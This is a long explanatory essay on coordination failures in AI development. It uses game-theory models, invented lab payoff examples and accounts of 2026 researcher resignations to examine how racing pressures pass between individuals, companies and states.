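# Coordination failure at several levels in AI development: how people, companies and states pass the dilemma on

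## What is a coordination dilemma, and who are the players in AI development?

A coordination dilemma is a situation in which several parties, each deciding separately, can end up with a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. Classic cases involve trade unions, fisheries and arms races. AI development is now another case because many of the people who build or govern advanced AI say that they would prefer slower and safer development, but that slowing down alone would only give someone else the lead.

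The argument centres on frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe how the dilemma could work among them. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, and its rivals cut theirs to keep up. All of them finish in roughly the same relative position as before, having invested less in safety than they would have liked. Grey and Segerie take this from earlier theoretical work, so it is reasoning about incentives rather than evidence of how companies behave.

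The strictest kind of coordination dilemma is the social dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do or expect, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. Game theorists call the uncooperative choice defection. A party defects when it chooses its own short-term advantage over the action that would be best if everyone took it. For an AI developer, that usually means developing faster than it thinks is safe. A company can defect without malice, and may do so reluctantly and understanding the consequences.

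### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of a social dilemma is a game for two players. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment in early 1950 in which two colleagues played it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker wanted to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists, so he came up with the story that gave the game its name, in which two prisoners must each decide whether to confess or stay silent.

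Two AI developers, A and B, can stand in for the prisoners. Each chooses between restraint (slower work, more testing) and racing. The payoffs below are illustrative, and higher is better. Each payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including its fear of an accident. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

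If B shows restraint, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by showing restraint and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which no player can gain by changing its own move alone. If one developer switches to restraint while the other keeps racing, its payoff falls from 1 to 0. This is the problem with unilateral restraint, which means slowing down or taking more care without assurance that rivals will do the same. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing.

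Nobody has measured these payoffs, but in a single round only their order matters, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Temptation (5) must exceed reward (3), reward must exceed punishment (1), and punishment must exceed the "sucker" payoff (0). The argument for racing would be the same if temptation were 500 instead of 5.

A promise does not help much here, because each developer still does better by breaking it. Grey and Segerie make the same point about real companies, which may sincerely intend to put safety first but cannot credibly commit to it without outside enforcement. Enforcement works by changing the payoffs. An authority could, for example, fine any developer that races. If the figures are treated as amounts, racing gains a developer 2 points against a careful rival and 1 point against a racing one, so any fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice in both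 cases. If the authority catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed 4. The penalty must therefore be heavier when verification (the means of checking that another party is keeping an agreement) is weaker.

Repetition can have some of the same effect. Suppose the two developers play the game repeatedly, and once one has raced, the other races in every later round. Racing first then gains a developer 2 points once but loses it 2 points in each later round, so restraint is worthwhile as long as the developers expect, on average, at least one more round. But in AI development, the game may not repeat. Grey and Segerie liken it to a winner-take-all contest in which the first to reach key capabilities captures a disproportionate share of the rewards. If one round could decide the outcome, the threat of later retaliation loses most of its deterrent effect.

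### Stag hunt and chicken

Small changes to the table produce different games with different remedies. If a developer gains less from rushing ahead of a careful rival than from arriving safely alongside it, the temptation payoff might fall from 5 to 2. The best reply to restraint would then be restraint (3 against 2), while the best reply to racing would still be racing (1 against 0). This game is called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning in Potentially Cooperative Decisions* gives an everyday example, a group assignment that succeeds only if everybody contributes.

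The stag hunt has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these figures, A should restrain itself if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Neither side is tempted to cheat a partner it trusts, so each needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back. Torges notes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that agreements in coordination games are generally self-enforcing, because a party that deviates harms itself as well as the other. His example is two friends choosing between two concerts. The point also applies to the stag hunt, except that a developer that begins to doubt its partner has good reason to resume racing, so evidence about the partner's conduct remains useful after the two have agreed.

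Suppose the payoff for mutual racing in the original table is −5 instead of 1, because a race between two careless developers ends in disaster for both. The game is then chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other to see who swerves first. Each developer still does best to race if the other holds back, but now does best to hold back if the other races, since 0 is better than −5. The equilibria are the two outcomes in which one developer holds back and the other races and takes the prize.

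Each player would like the other to yield. The textbook chapter *Social Dilemmas*, which uses the phrase "social dilemma" more loosely than the definition above allows, advises a driver to swerve if there is good evidence that the opponent is suicidal. That advice gives the opponent a motive to look suicidal. With the figures here, racing is the better choice only for a developer that thinks its rival is more than five-sevenths (about 71%) likely to back down, but two overconfident developers can both believe this and race. They lack a way to back down without giving the rival everything, such as a step that both take at the same moment.

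| Payoff to one developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races while the other restrains | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | −5 |
| Restrains while the other races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibria | Both race | Both restrain, or both race | One races, one restrains |
| Remedy | Enforcement | Assurance | A way to back down |

People who disagree about the dangers and rewards of AI will fill in the table differently. Someone who thinks competition brings large benefits at little risk might give mutual racing a 4. Racing would then be each side's best choice and better for both than mutual restraint, so there would be no dilemma. Scholars who do see a dilemma disagree about which game fits the race between states.

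### From trade unions to Moloch

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) extended the two-player game to large groups in *The Logic of Collective Action*. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act together to pursue a common interest, even when they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. They will do so only if they are coerced or if those who contribute receive a separate reward. Many social scientists had assumed that a common interest was enough. Olson concluded that trade unions could not usually survive without some form of compulsory membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem* describes his problem as a many-player prisoner's dilemma and illustrates it with clean air, which a person can enjoy without doing anything to keep it clean.

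Olson argued that this problem is less severe in small groups. Their members may make some voluntary effort, though usually less than would be best for the group, and the larger members tend to bear a disproportionate share of the burden. Frontier AI development looks more like a small group than a mass union. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, graded seven AI companies on their preparations for existential risk, and Grey and Segerie report that none scored above a D. The grades fit Olson's prediction of some effort but not enough, though they are one advocacy group's judgement and could have other explanations.

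The best-known illustration of the problem is the shared pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, while everyone who uses the pasture bears the damage from overgrazing. If an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does 2 of damage, split equally among ten herdsmen, the owner bears only 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead. But if all ten add an animal, each gains 1, bears 2 of damage, and ends up 1 worse off.

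Economists call the damage that falls on the other nine an externality, meaning a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it. Pollution has the same structure, as Hardin observed. So does a risky AI release, if the company keeps the revenue and the public bears most of the harm. Grey and Segerie contrast this with the drug industry, where approval rules and legal liability make the manufacturer bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. The payoff table for A and B leaves out the public. An outcome that is good for both developers can be bad for everyone else, as when rival companies cooperate to fix prices.

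Hardin did not trust appeals to conscience. He argued that people who respond to them end up at a disadvantage to people who do not, so over time the appeals eliminate the conscience they rely on. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", with taxes and parking meters among his examples. He was mainly concerned with population growth and wanted to end the freedom to have as many children as one likes, but his argument about the pasture does not depend on that conclusion.

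In *The Tragedy of the Common Revisited*, Beryl Crowe (1969) criticized this remedy, doubting that modern societies had the shared values or effective coercive power that Hardin took for granted and warning that regulators tend to end up serving the interests they regulate. Others showed that coercion from above is not always necessary. The encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons* credits Elinor Ostrom, a 2009 Nobel laureate in economics, with documenting local communities that manage a shared resource without top-down regulation. Those communities controlled access to the resource they shared, which no group of AI companies can yet do.

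The blogger Scott Alexander (2014) brought these ideas into the discussion of AI in *Meditations on Moloch*. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg in which the god Moloch stands for whatever makes civilisation cruel even though nobody wants it to be. Alexander listed fourteen traps, among them polluting fish farmers, scientific journals that reward unreliable results, and arms races, and found the same mechanism in all of them. One competitor sees a chance to gain an edge by sacrificing something everyone values, and the others must follow or fall behind, until nobody has an edge and the valued thing is gone. Alexander thought that technology would keep creating such chances, and that a machine far more intelligent than people could either complete the process or, if it shared human values, stop it.

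He also listed forces that restrain the traps, including physical limits, customers who refuse bad products, and institutions that punish defectors. One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that he is still too pessimistic and that the outlook improves considerably if people are 95% selfish rather than completely selfish.

### Individuals, companies and states

AI development has three levels, or kinds of decision-maker: individuals, companies and states. Each controls different things.

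Individuals, from junior researchers to chief executives, decide where to work, what to work on and what to sign. In 2023 hundreds of AI experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People give up little by signing a statement, but those who resign lose their salary and their say in what the company does next, and the employer can usually hire someone else.

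Companies decide when to train a new model, how long to test it and when to release it. They can also publish a model's trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run or alter. A company can set rules for its own staff, but it has no authority over its competitors.

States decide what to permit, what to fund and what to agree with other states. In 2023, a US executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but President Trump later rescinded it. A state can therefore impose the kind of coercion Hardin had in mind on its own companies, and can also lift it, but it has no comparable power over another state.

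Treating a company or a state as one player is a simplification. Olson expected corporations to serve their stockholders and states to serve their citizens, but he added that some organisations serve only their leaders and that states often have ambitions separate from those of their citizens. A chief executive is a player at two levels, as an individual with a career to consider and as the person who sets the company's release schedule.

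An employee may defer to the company's position, the company may defer to the market and the nation, and the nation may defer to its rival. The question is whether the same dilemma recurs at each level and whether anything ends it.

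## How does solving the dilemma at one level pass it to the next?

A company can stop its researchers from competing with each other to skip tests, and a government can do the same to its companies. Neither has that power over outsiders. The regress of dilemmas is the claim that settling the dilemma among the players at one level turns the group into a single player in the same dilemma at the next level. The reasoning has five steps:

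1. The members of a group each gain by racing one another, though all of them would do better if all held back.
2. An authority over the group can make them hold back.
3. The group has rivals, and no authority stands over the group and its rivals together.
4. The authority answers only for its own members. It ignores harm to outsiders, and it counts whatever its members take from outsiders as a gain.
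5. The authority therefore lets its members race, or orders them to, whenever it expects the group to come out ahead.

Suppose researchers at an AI company skip safety checks to get their results out before their colleagues do. Management can require the same checks of everyone, so that careful researchers no longer lose out to careless ones. But if the checks allow a competitor to release first, management has a reason to relax them for the whole staff. A government can impose the checks on every company in the country, but it has the same reason to relax them if foreign companies would benefit.

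The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made this argument in *Leviathan* (1651), where he described people who live without any common power over them. Some attack for gain and others for reputation, but many attack out of distrust, because striking first is the safest course when nobody can rely on a neighbour's restraint. Even people who would be content with little have to build up their power. Hobbes thought each person should give up the freedom to do anything he likes if others do so too. If the others will not, nobody has a reason to go first, because he would "expose himself to prey".

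Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to keep everyone in awe. Yet he saw that sovereigns themselves live without a common power, and described them as standing "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. The same king keeps order among his subjects and contends with other kings, securing his power, as Hobbes wrote, "at home by laws, or abroad by wars".

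Hobbes did not call for a sovereign over the sovereigns in that chapter. He thought that their rivalry caused less misery than a war among individuals, because rulers who arm against each other also protect their subjects' farming, building and trading. The oldest version of the regress therefore comes with a reason for tolerating it. Whether that reason applies to AI depends on who is harmed. A fort does little damage to the people living behind it, but an accident with a powerful AI system could hurt the population of the country that built it as badly as any other.

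### An invented example with four labs

A small example with invented numbers shows when an authority would hold its members back. Two countries have two AI labs each. A lab that goes fast gains 6 by taking 3 from its domestic rival and 1.5 from each of the two foreign labs. It also creates a risk that lowers all four labs' payoffs by *c* each, including its own.

Let *c* be 1. The fast lab gains 6 and bears 1 in risk, so it nets +5. Its country's result is the sum for both domestic labs. The 3 that the fast lab took from the other domestic lab cancels out, and each lab bears 1 in risk, which leaves 6 − 3 − 2 = +1. For the world, all the gains cancel out and four labs each bear 1 in risk, so the result is −4.

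A regulator that fully controlled both domestic labs and cared about no one else would therefore let them race, and so would a regulator in the other country. If all four labs race, each gains 6, loses 6 to the others and bears the risk from all four, so each ends at −4, whereas each would have had 0 if none had raced.

| Who decides | Gain taken from outsiders | Harm borne by its own labs | Net result when *c* = 1 | Holds back if |
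|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lab | 6 | *c* | +5 | *c* is above 6 |
| A country | 3 | 2*c* | +1 | *c* is above 1.5 |
| A world authority | 0 | 4*c* | −4 | *c* is above 0 |

Each threshold in the last column is the value of *c* at which the harm in the third column equals the gain in the second. A decision-maker holds back when the harm to its own side exceeds what its side takes from others. A wider group has a lower threshold because more of the harm falls inside it and there are fewer outsiders to take from.

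The dilemma can therefore stop at the national level. If *c* is 2, a lab left to itself still races, because it nets +4. But its country nets 6 − 3 − 4 = −1, so each government would stop its own labs whatever the other did, and they would not need a treaty. In this example, national law is enough for any risk between 1.5 and 6. It fails when the risk is above zero but below 1.5, and the two governments then face the following game. Each government either holds back both of its labs or lets both race. The figures are country totals when *c* is 1, with country A's total listed first.

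| | B holds back | B lets its labs race |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| **A lets its labs race** | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, as the regress argument implies. Each government does better by letting its labs race, whatever the other does, so both let them race and each gets a payoff of −8.

Each decision-maker responds to the harm it perceives. Two governments with identical labs will act differently if one believes that *c* is 1 and the other believes that it is 2. Sufficiently bad news about the size of the risk could therefore push a government's estimate past the threshold and change its policy, even if its relations with its rival stay the same. Reassuring research could lead a government that had been holding back to let its labs race.

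The example also assumes that each fast lab adds the same amount of risk. In practice, a fast lab may add less risk when others are already racing, which is what people mean when they say that someone else will build the technology anyway. Suppose a fast lab adds 2 to everyone's risk if the other country holds back, but only 1 if the other country races. Each government would then hold back if it expected the other to, and race if it expected the other to race. This is a stag hunt, so governments can end up in a different game from the one their labs were playing among themselves.

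### Pressure from above

In the regress, the dilemma moves upwards. Pressure also moves downwards when rivalry between states gives companies a reason to hurry, and rivalry between companies gives their staff a reason to hurry too.

An opinion piece in the Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, describes a scenario in which the American company OpenAI adds six months of safety testing while its competitors Anthropic and Google continue at full speed, and OpenAI could lose its lead. In a second scenario, all US companies slow down while companies elsewhere continue, so competitiveness and national security also become part of the decision. An executive who has heard the second scenario has one more reason not to add the six months, even if a domestic competitor is willing to wait.

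The pressure can mean longer hours for staff. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Ali Dasdan, 2025) mentions China's "996" culture of working from 9 am to 9 pm, six days a week, which some US start-ups have copied to match its intensity. This example is anecdotal, and start-ups had other reasons to want long days before 996 became known in America.

The four-lab example shows when foreign competition is a lab's real reason for racing and when it is only a convenient one. Without the foreign labs, a fast lab gains only the 3 that it takes from its domestic rival. With *c* at 1 it still nets +2, so it would race even without foreign competition. Only a lab that puts the risk between 3 and 6 races because of the foreign labs. They do change the regulator's choice, because a fast lab leaves the country 2 worse off without them and 1 better off with them. So a company that talks about foreign rivals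 may be describing something that has little effect on its own choice but a large effect on whether the government regulates it.

A government may also push a company to race when it would rather wait. Suppose a lab thinks that *c* is 7, which makes racing a loss of 1, while its government thinks that *c* is 1 and expects the country to gain. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the lab to race, and the government would see it as only a transfer within the country. The government would then have gone from tolerating the race to bringing the country's most cautious party into it.

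### Where the premises are weak

The example assumes that whatever a fast lab gains, another lab loses. Many supporters of rapid development would reject that, because new technology also creates wealth. Suppose a fast lab gains an extra 5 without taking it from anyone. With *c* at 1, even a world authority would let it go ahead, since 5 is more than the total harm of 4. If all four labs race, each ends at +1, and there is no dilemma at any level. If the extra gain were 2, each would end at −2 and the dilemma would remain.

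Authorities have much more power over their members at some levels than at others. Management can change a researcher's tasks within a week. To control companies, a government needs a law, inspectors who understand the technology, and companies that don't move abroad. Dasdan argues that strict rules in one country would push AI development into less cautious ones, a conclusion he takes from earlier formal work on races. If he is right, companies would keep racing each other under national law, some of them from other countries, and the dilemma would not pass up to states. But a government can also set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell to its residents, so it can bind some labs based elsewhere.

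No authority stands over rival states, and this premise looks the safest of the five. How much it matters depends on how much a country's labs can take from foreign ones. If a fast lab took 5 of its 6 from the domestic rival and only 0.5 from each foreign lab, its country would hold it back once *c* exceeded 0.5, rather than 1.5. A government loses less by being strict when its companies compete mainly with each other. If all 6 came from abroad, the threshold would rise to 3.

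The example also assumes that a government answers only for its own side, but it counts only the labs on that side and leaves out the public. If each fast lab also does harm *p* to the population of each country, a government that cares about its citizens will hold its labs back when 2*c* + *p* exceeds 3. With *c* at 1, any *p* above 1 is enough. The public may also gain from better products, so *p* could be negative, and the government would then be keener to race than the example suggests. Either way, the regress is strongest where a government treats the interests of its AI companies as the national interest.

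People, companies and states also have different options for leaving the race. David Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested and in September 2026 accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon gave up money, but he was able to leave. A frontier developer has to give up most of its business to leave the race, and a state cannot move away from its rivals.

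### Cooperation without a single authority

Hobbes and the regress argument share the assumption that a group escapes its dilemma only when someone with power over the whole group imposes a solution. Elinor Ostrom documented counterexamples in local communities that managed fisheries, forests and irrigation systems under their own rules. In Nepal, irrigation systems run by farmers were on average in better repair than those run by the government, and they distributed water more fairly.

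The arrangements that lasted had several features in common. Members knew who was entitled to use the resource. Users, or people who answered to them, kept watch, and penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. Where a local resource belonged to a larger system, such as a canal fed by a river that other villages also used, the institutions were nested, with small groups making rules for their own stretch and taking part in larger bodies that dealt with what they shared.

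In the regress, a group that has solved its internal problem becomes a closed bloc with a single will. Nesting directly challenges this, because members of a nested system keep dealing with outsiders at several levels at once. In AI, safety researchers in rival companies would compare test results, companies in different countries would agree on release standards, and regulators would exchange inspectors, all without waiting for a world authority.

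Ostrom (2009), in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, extended the idea to climate change, where no government has authority over all the parties. A polycentric system has many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. Ostrom argued that policies adopted only at the global scale were unlikely to win enough trust from citizens and firms, and that people take responsibility more readily in small and medium-sized units, linked by information networks and by monitoring at every level. According to Cole (2015), in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy*, the lack of progress in global negotiations led other scholars to take up the idea and look for workable policies below the global level.

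Ostrom called the recommendation of a single authority at the top inherently weak because of free-riding. She therefore accepted that the problem is hard to solve at the top level, but rejected the inference that lower levels can do little until someone solves it there.

Her evidence only partly applies to AI. The farmers could see how much water their neighbours took, while a lab cannot easily see what a competitor is training. Her village institutions also worked within states that at least let the users make their own rules, and no authority above the states does the same for them. Her climate paper was only a proposal, based on successes in much smaller groups.

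Still, the four labs suggest that she was right about something the regress argument overlooks. In a single round, contact between the players changes nothing, because each does better by racing whatever the others do. Suppose instead that the game repeats and, as in the earlier example with two developers, if one player races, all of them race in every later round. A lab that races while the others hold back gains 5 once and then loses 4 in each later round, so it will hold back only if it expects at least 1.25 further rounds on average. A country that does the same gains 2 once and then loses 8 in each later round, so expecting an average of 0.25 further rounds is enough for it to hold back.

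The dilemma governments face has the same form as the one among the labs, but it is milder. A government gains nothing when one of its labs takes business from the other, which removes much of the temptation, and it bears the harm to both. The difference matters less when the perceived risk is very small. With *c* at 0.1, the labs would need to expect nearly 15 further rounds and the countries 7. All of this assumes that cheating is visible and that no single round decides the contest.

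### One trap or many

Dasdan, a technologist writing alone and with the help of AI systems, makes the most ambitious recent case that the trap is structural. His working paper treats long working hours and the AI race as the same kind of "tragedy", which he defines by five conditions. Several independent players each choose between restraint and advantage. Choosing advantage harms the others. It also leaves a player better off than restraint would, whatever the others do. All would prefer universal restraint to universal racing. Finally, something hinders enforcement, such as the lack of a common authority or the difficulty of checking compliance.

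He then offers a theorem that, in a game with several players who can harm each other, the remaining three conditions are together necessary and sufficient for universal racing to be the only equilibrium, to be worse for everyone and to persist. Much of this is true by construction. Racing is the only equilibrium because each player does better by racing whatever the others do, and the rest largely restates the conditions about collective loss and enforcement.

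The theorem is wrong that racing must be the better choice for every player. Suppose developer A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the previous section and developer B has the stag hunt payoffs. B would hold back if A did, but A races whatever B does, so B races too. This is the only equilibrium, and both get 1 when they could have had 3. Because one tempted player is enough to cause this outcome, the trap is easier to fall into than the theorem implies, but a remedy aimed at that player alone could be enough.

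Dasdan reports that eight familiar problems, including overgrazing and climate change, all meet his conditions, but he is wrong about one of them, bank runs. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank gains nothing by rushing to withdraw, so withdrawing is not always the better choice, and the game is closer to a stag hunt. Since his test passes bank runs, it would probably pass many other problems that don't meet the conditions.

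Dasdan argues informally that racing is always the better choice for an AI developer. A developer that races against careful rivals gains a decisive lead, and one that holds back against racing rivals becomes obsolete. Elsewhere he maintains that catastrophe would harm winners and losers alike, and that a race makes the expected value of winning negative. These claims are in tension, because if racing against careful rivals leaves a developer worse off, it should hold back when they do. Dasdan could answer that a developer with a comfortable lead would have time to be careful, and that only a close race is ruinous. That may be true, but he does not model it.

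Dasdan also ranks the tragedies by severity. He rates each of five conditions as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000), multiplies the ratings and takes the fifth root. Transformative AI gets two high ratings and three extreme ones, for a score of 3,981. Climate change, bank runs and the nuclear standoff each score 1,000. The difference is a factor of about four, less than one order of magnitude, although Dasdan describes it as "orders of magnitude". The ratings are his own, and raising just one by a step multiplies the score by about 1.6. He scores today's competition between AI companies at roughly 1,000, level with climate change, but his formula yields 1,585.

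Dasdan also suggests a simpler measure, the gain from breaking ranks divided by the loss from a general race, and treats any value below 1 as a sign that coordination is feasible. In the four-lab example, the measure is 1.25 for the labs and 0.25 for the countries. By his standard, the difficult problem becomes manageable when it passes from the labs to the countries. His formal framework can't represent this change because it treats companies, universities, nations and open-source communities as players in a single game, with no levels.

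He uses working hours to show why remedies fail at each successive level. A firm that shortens its working week alone loses customers to firms that do not. An agreement within the industry breaks down when members secretly work longer. A national law limiting hours drives production abroad, and the International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, cannot punish a country that ignores them. He writes that effective global standards would mean "solving a higher-order coordination problem".

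His figures for Europe are less gloomy. Germans work about 1,350 hours a year and Americans about 1,800. Dasdan compares both with the 780 hours implied by the fifteen-hour week that the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined in 1930, and concludes that even Europe has managed only a partial and costly escape that is wearing away. But a gap of 450 hours between two rich trading economies is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition from abroad defeats national rules. Dasdan acknowledges that the pressure may be weaker in work that does not compete across borders, as one would expect from the four labs. The gap may also have nothing to do with coordination. The economist Edward Prescott attributed it to taxes, although Dasdan replies that workers often cannot choose their hours.

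His other main piece of evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons. Two armies that are already fighting have little reason to hold back, so the example is better evidence about war than about states that are at peace and still trading with each other.

Dasdan says a verifiable voluntary pause in AI development would prove him wrong if it lasted at least twelve months and the major developers took part. So would a global cap on capabilities or on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) that nobody broke, or a policy change that removed any one of his five conditions. Yet he also cites deposit insurance as evidence in his favour, even though in his account it ended bank runs for insured depositors by removing one of those conditions.

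## Why do people who fear the technology keep building it?

A researcher who thinks her employer is building something dangerous can stop working on it without waiting for a law or a treaty, but many stay. Some like the work or the pay, and some think the benefits justify the risk. Others fear the technology but expect the company to hire someone else if they leave, which is known as the replaceability argument.

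Suppose an employee quits, and the company fills her post with probability *r* with someone who does the job equally well. Her departure removes, on average, only (1 − *r*) of her contribution. If a year of her work brings a dangerous capability ten days closer and *r* is 0.9, a year away from the job delays the capability by an average of one day. To achieve that delay, she gives up perhaps $500,000 in salary and $2 million in shares, along with any say in how the company handles risk. She bears all of these losses herself, while everyone shares the benefit of the extra day.

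Leaving can do harm if her replacement is less careful. If she adds 10 units of risk and her replacement would add *h*, her departure changes the total risk by *rh* − 10. With *r* at 0.9, leaving increases the total if *h* exceeds about 11.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he writes that many safety researchers he knows feel trapped: if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

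Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic a few days before Benton's essay appeared, gave a similar account of the company. In his announcement, as it appears in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he says that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe they have to get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. If he is right, the dilemma explains the behaviour of only some people who build AI.

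### How replaceable are they?

People who want to stay have a motive to overestimate *r*. A company can probably find another competent engineer, but it may have no substitute for the few people who know how to run its largest training projects. High pay suggests that someone is hard to replace, since companies rarely promise millions to a person they could replace within a month, though it may also reflect a bidding war between companies. The people who would lose most by leaving are therefore often those whose departure would matter most. If *r* is 0.5, the researcher in the example causes five days of delay instead of one, at a fifth of the price per day. But senior staff also give up more influence when they leave.

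The simple formula omits two effects of researchers leaving. A researcher who moves to a rival takes her contribution with her, so the industry as a whole may not slow down. If the most worried people leave first, they leave the decisions to colleagues who worry less.

A different objection is that *r* does not settle whether a person may take part, just as a thief cannot excuse himself by saying that somebody else would have taken the car. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that does research on them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that simply comparing outcomes missed each person's special responsibility for what he himself does.

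The reply is that George's clear conscience does nothing for the people whom the more zealous chemist's weapons might kill. Someone who accepts that reply can reasonably stay at an AI company, but only if she is right that someone more zealous would replace her and she uses her position to reduce the risk. Researchers also have choices besides staying or leaving. In his announcement, Coxon asked them whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

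### What two resignations changed

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. On 8 September he wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), he suggested that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

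He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners under pressure. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. His testimony is therefore better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of what the company had done.

The announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied by publicly agreeing with Coxon. Hubinger did not resign, although he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

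Benton had planned to explain his own departure eventually, and Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. He was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and hoped to show that outside checks on the companies were possible. In October Coxon gave evidence to the New York City Council.

The replaceability formula counts only the work a person does, so it leaves out the effect of quitting and publicly explaining why. Anthropic could fill Coxon's post, but his replacement could not tell the public why Coxon had left. An insider's warning is also more believable when the insider gives something up to make it. Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation.

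His sacrifice was partial, because he kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University in November, he called the shares "blood money" and then admitted that he liked money, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). After people ridiculed him on social media, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

There is no sign that Coxon's departure slowed either company. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slower pace a few days later, but he had already signed a statement on the subject in July. Anthropic went public in November and ended its first day of trading valued at about $1.3 trillion. Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026) notes that most of Coxon's former colleagues had just become multimillionaires. Coxon spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day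 of the debut. He had by then concluded that only political action would slow the companies down.

### Founding a safer rival

Some people who distrusted the leading developer started a competitor. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent Elon Musk an email that became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI as a non-profit that December.

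Altman was applying the replaceability argument to the technology itself. If somebody is certain to build it, the only open question is who. The same thought appealed to some of OpenAI's own staff, who left in 2021 and founded Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, they wanted to put AI safety first. Anthropic thus joined the race out of dissatisfaction with OpenAI, which had itself entered out of distrust of Google.

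A founder who reasons this way is betting that their caution will reduce the risk more than added competition increases it, though they can't be sure how rivals will respond. Suppose an existing developer, working alone, has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful newcomer would have a 10% chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, the newcomer's entry lowers the overall risk from 20% to 15%. But competition may make both of them hurry. If that adds more than 5 percentage points to each developer's risk, the newcomer has increased the overall risk.

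Anthropic's founders may not be able to vouch for their own caution for long. Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's Safeguards Research Team, left in early 2026. In his farewell post he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that the organisation constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The Decoder links his departure to the company's growing commercialisation and its need to raise billions of dollars. Anthropic's defenders can answer that without the company, people who cared less would have led AI development. Nobody can observe that alternative, so it is hard to tell whether the founders' bet was right.

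### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Pacing means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.

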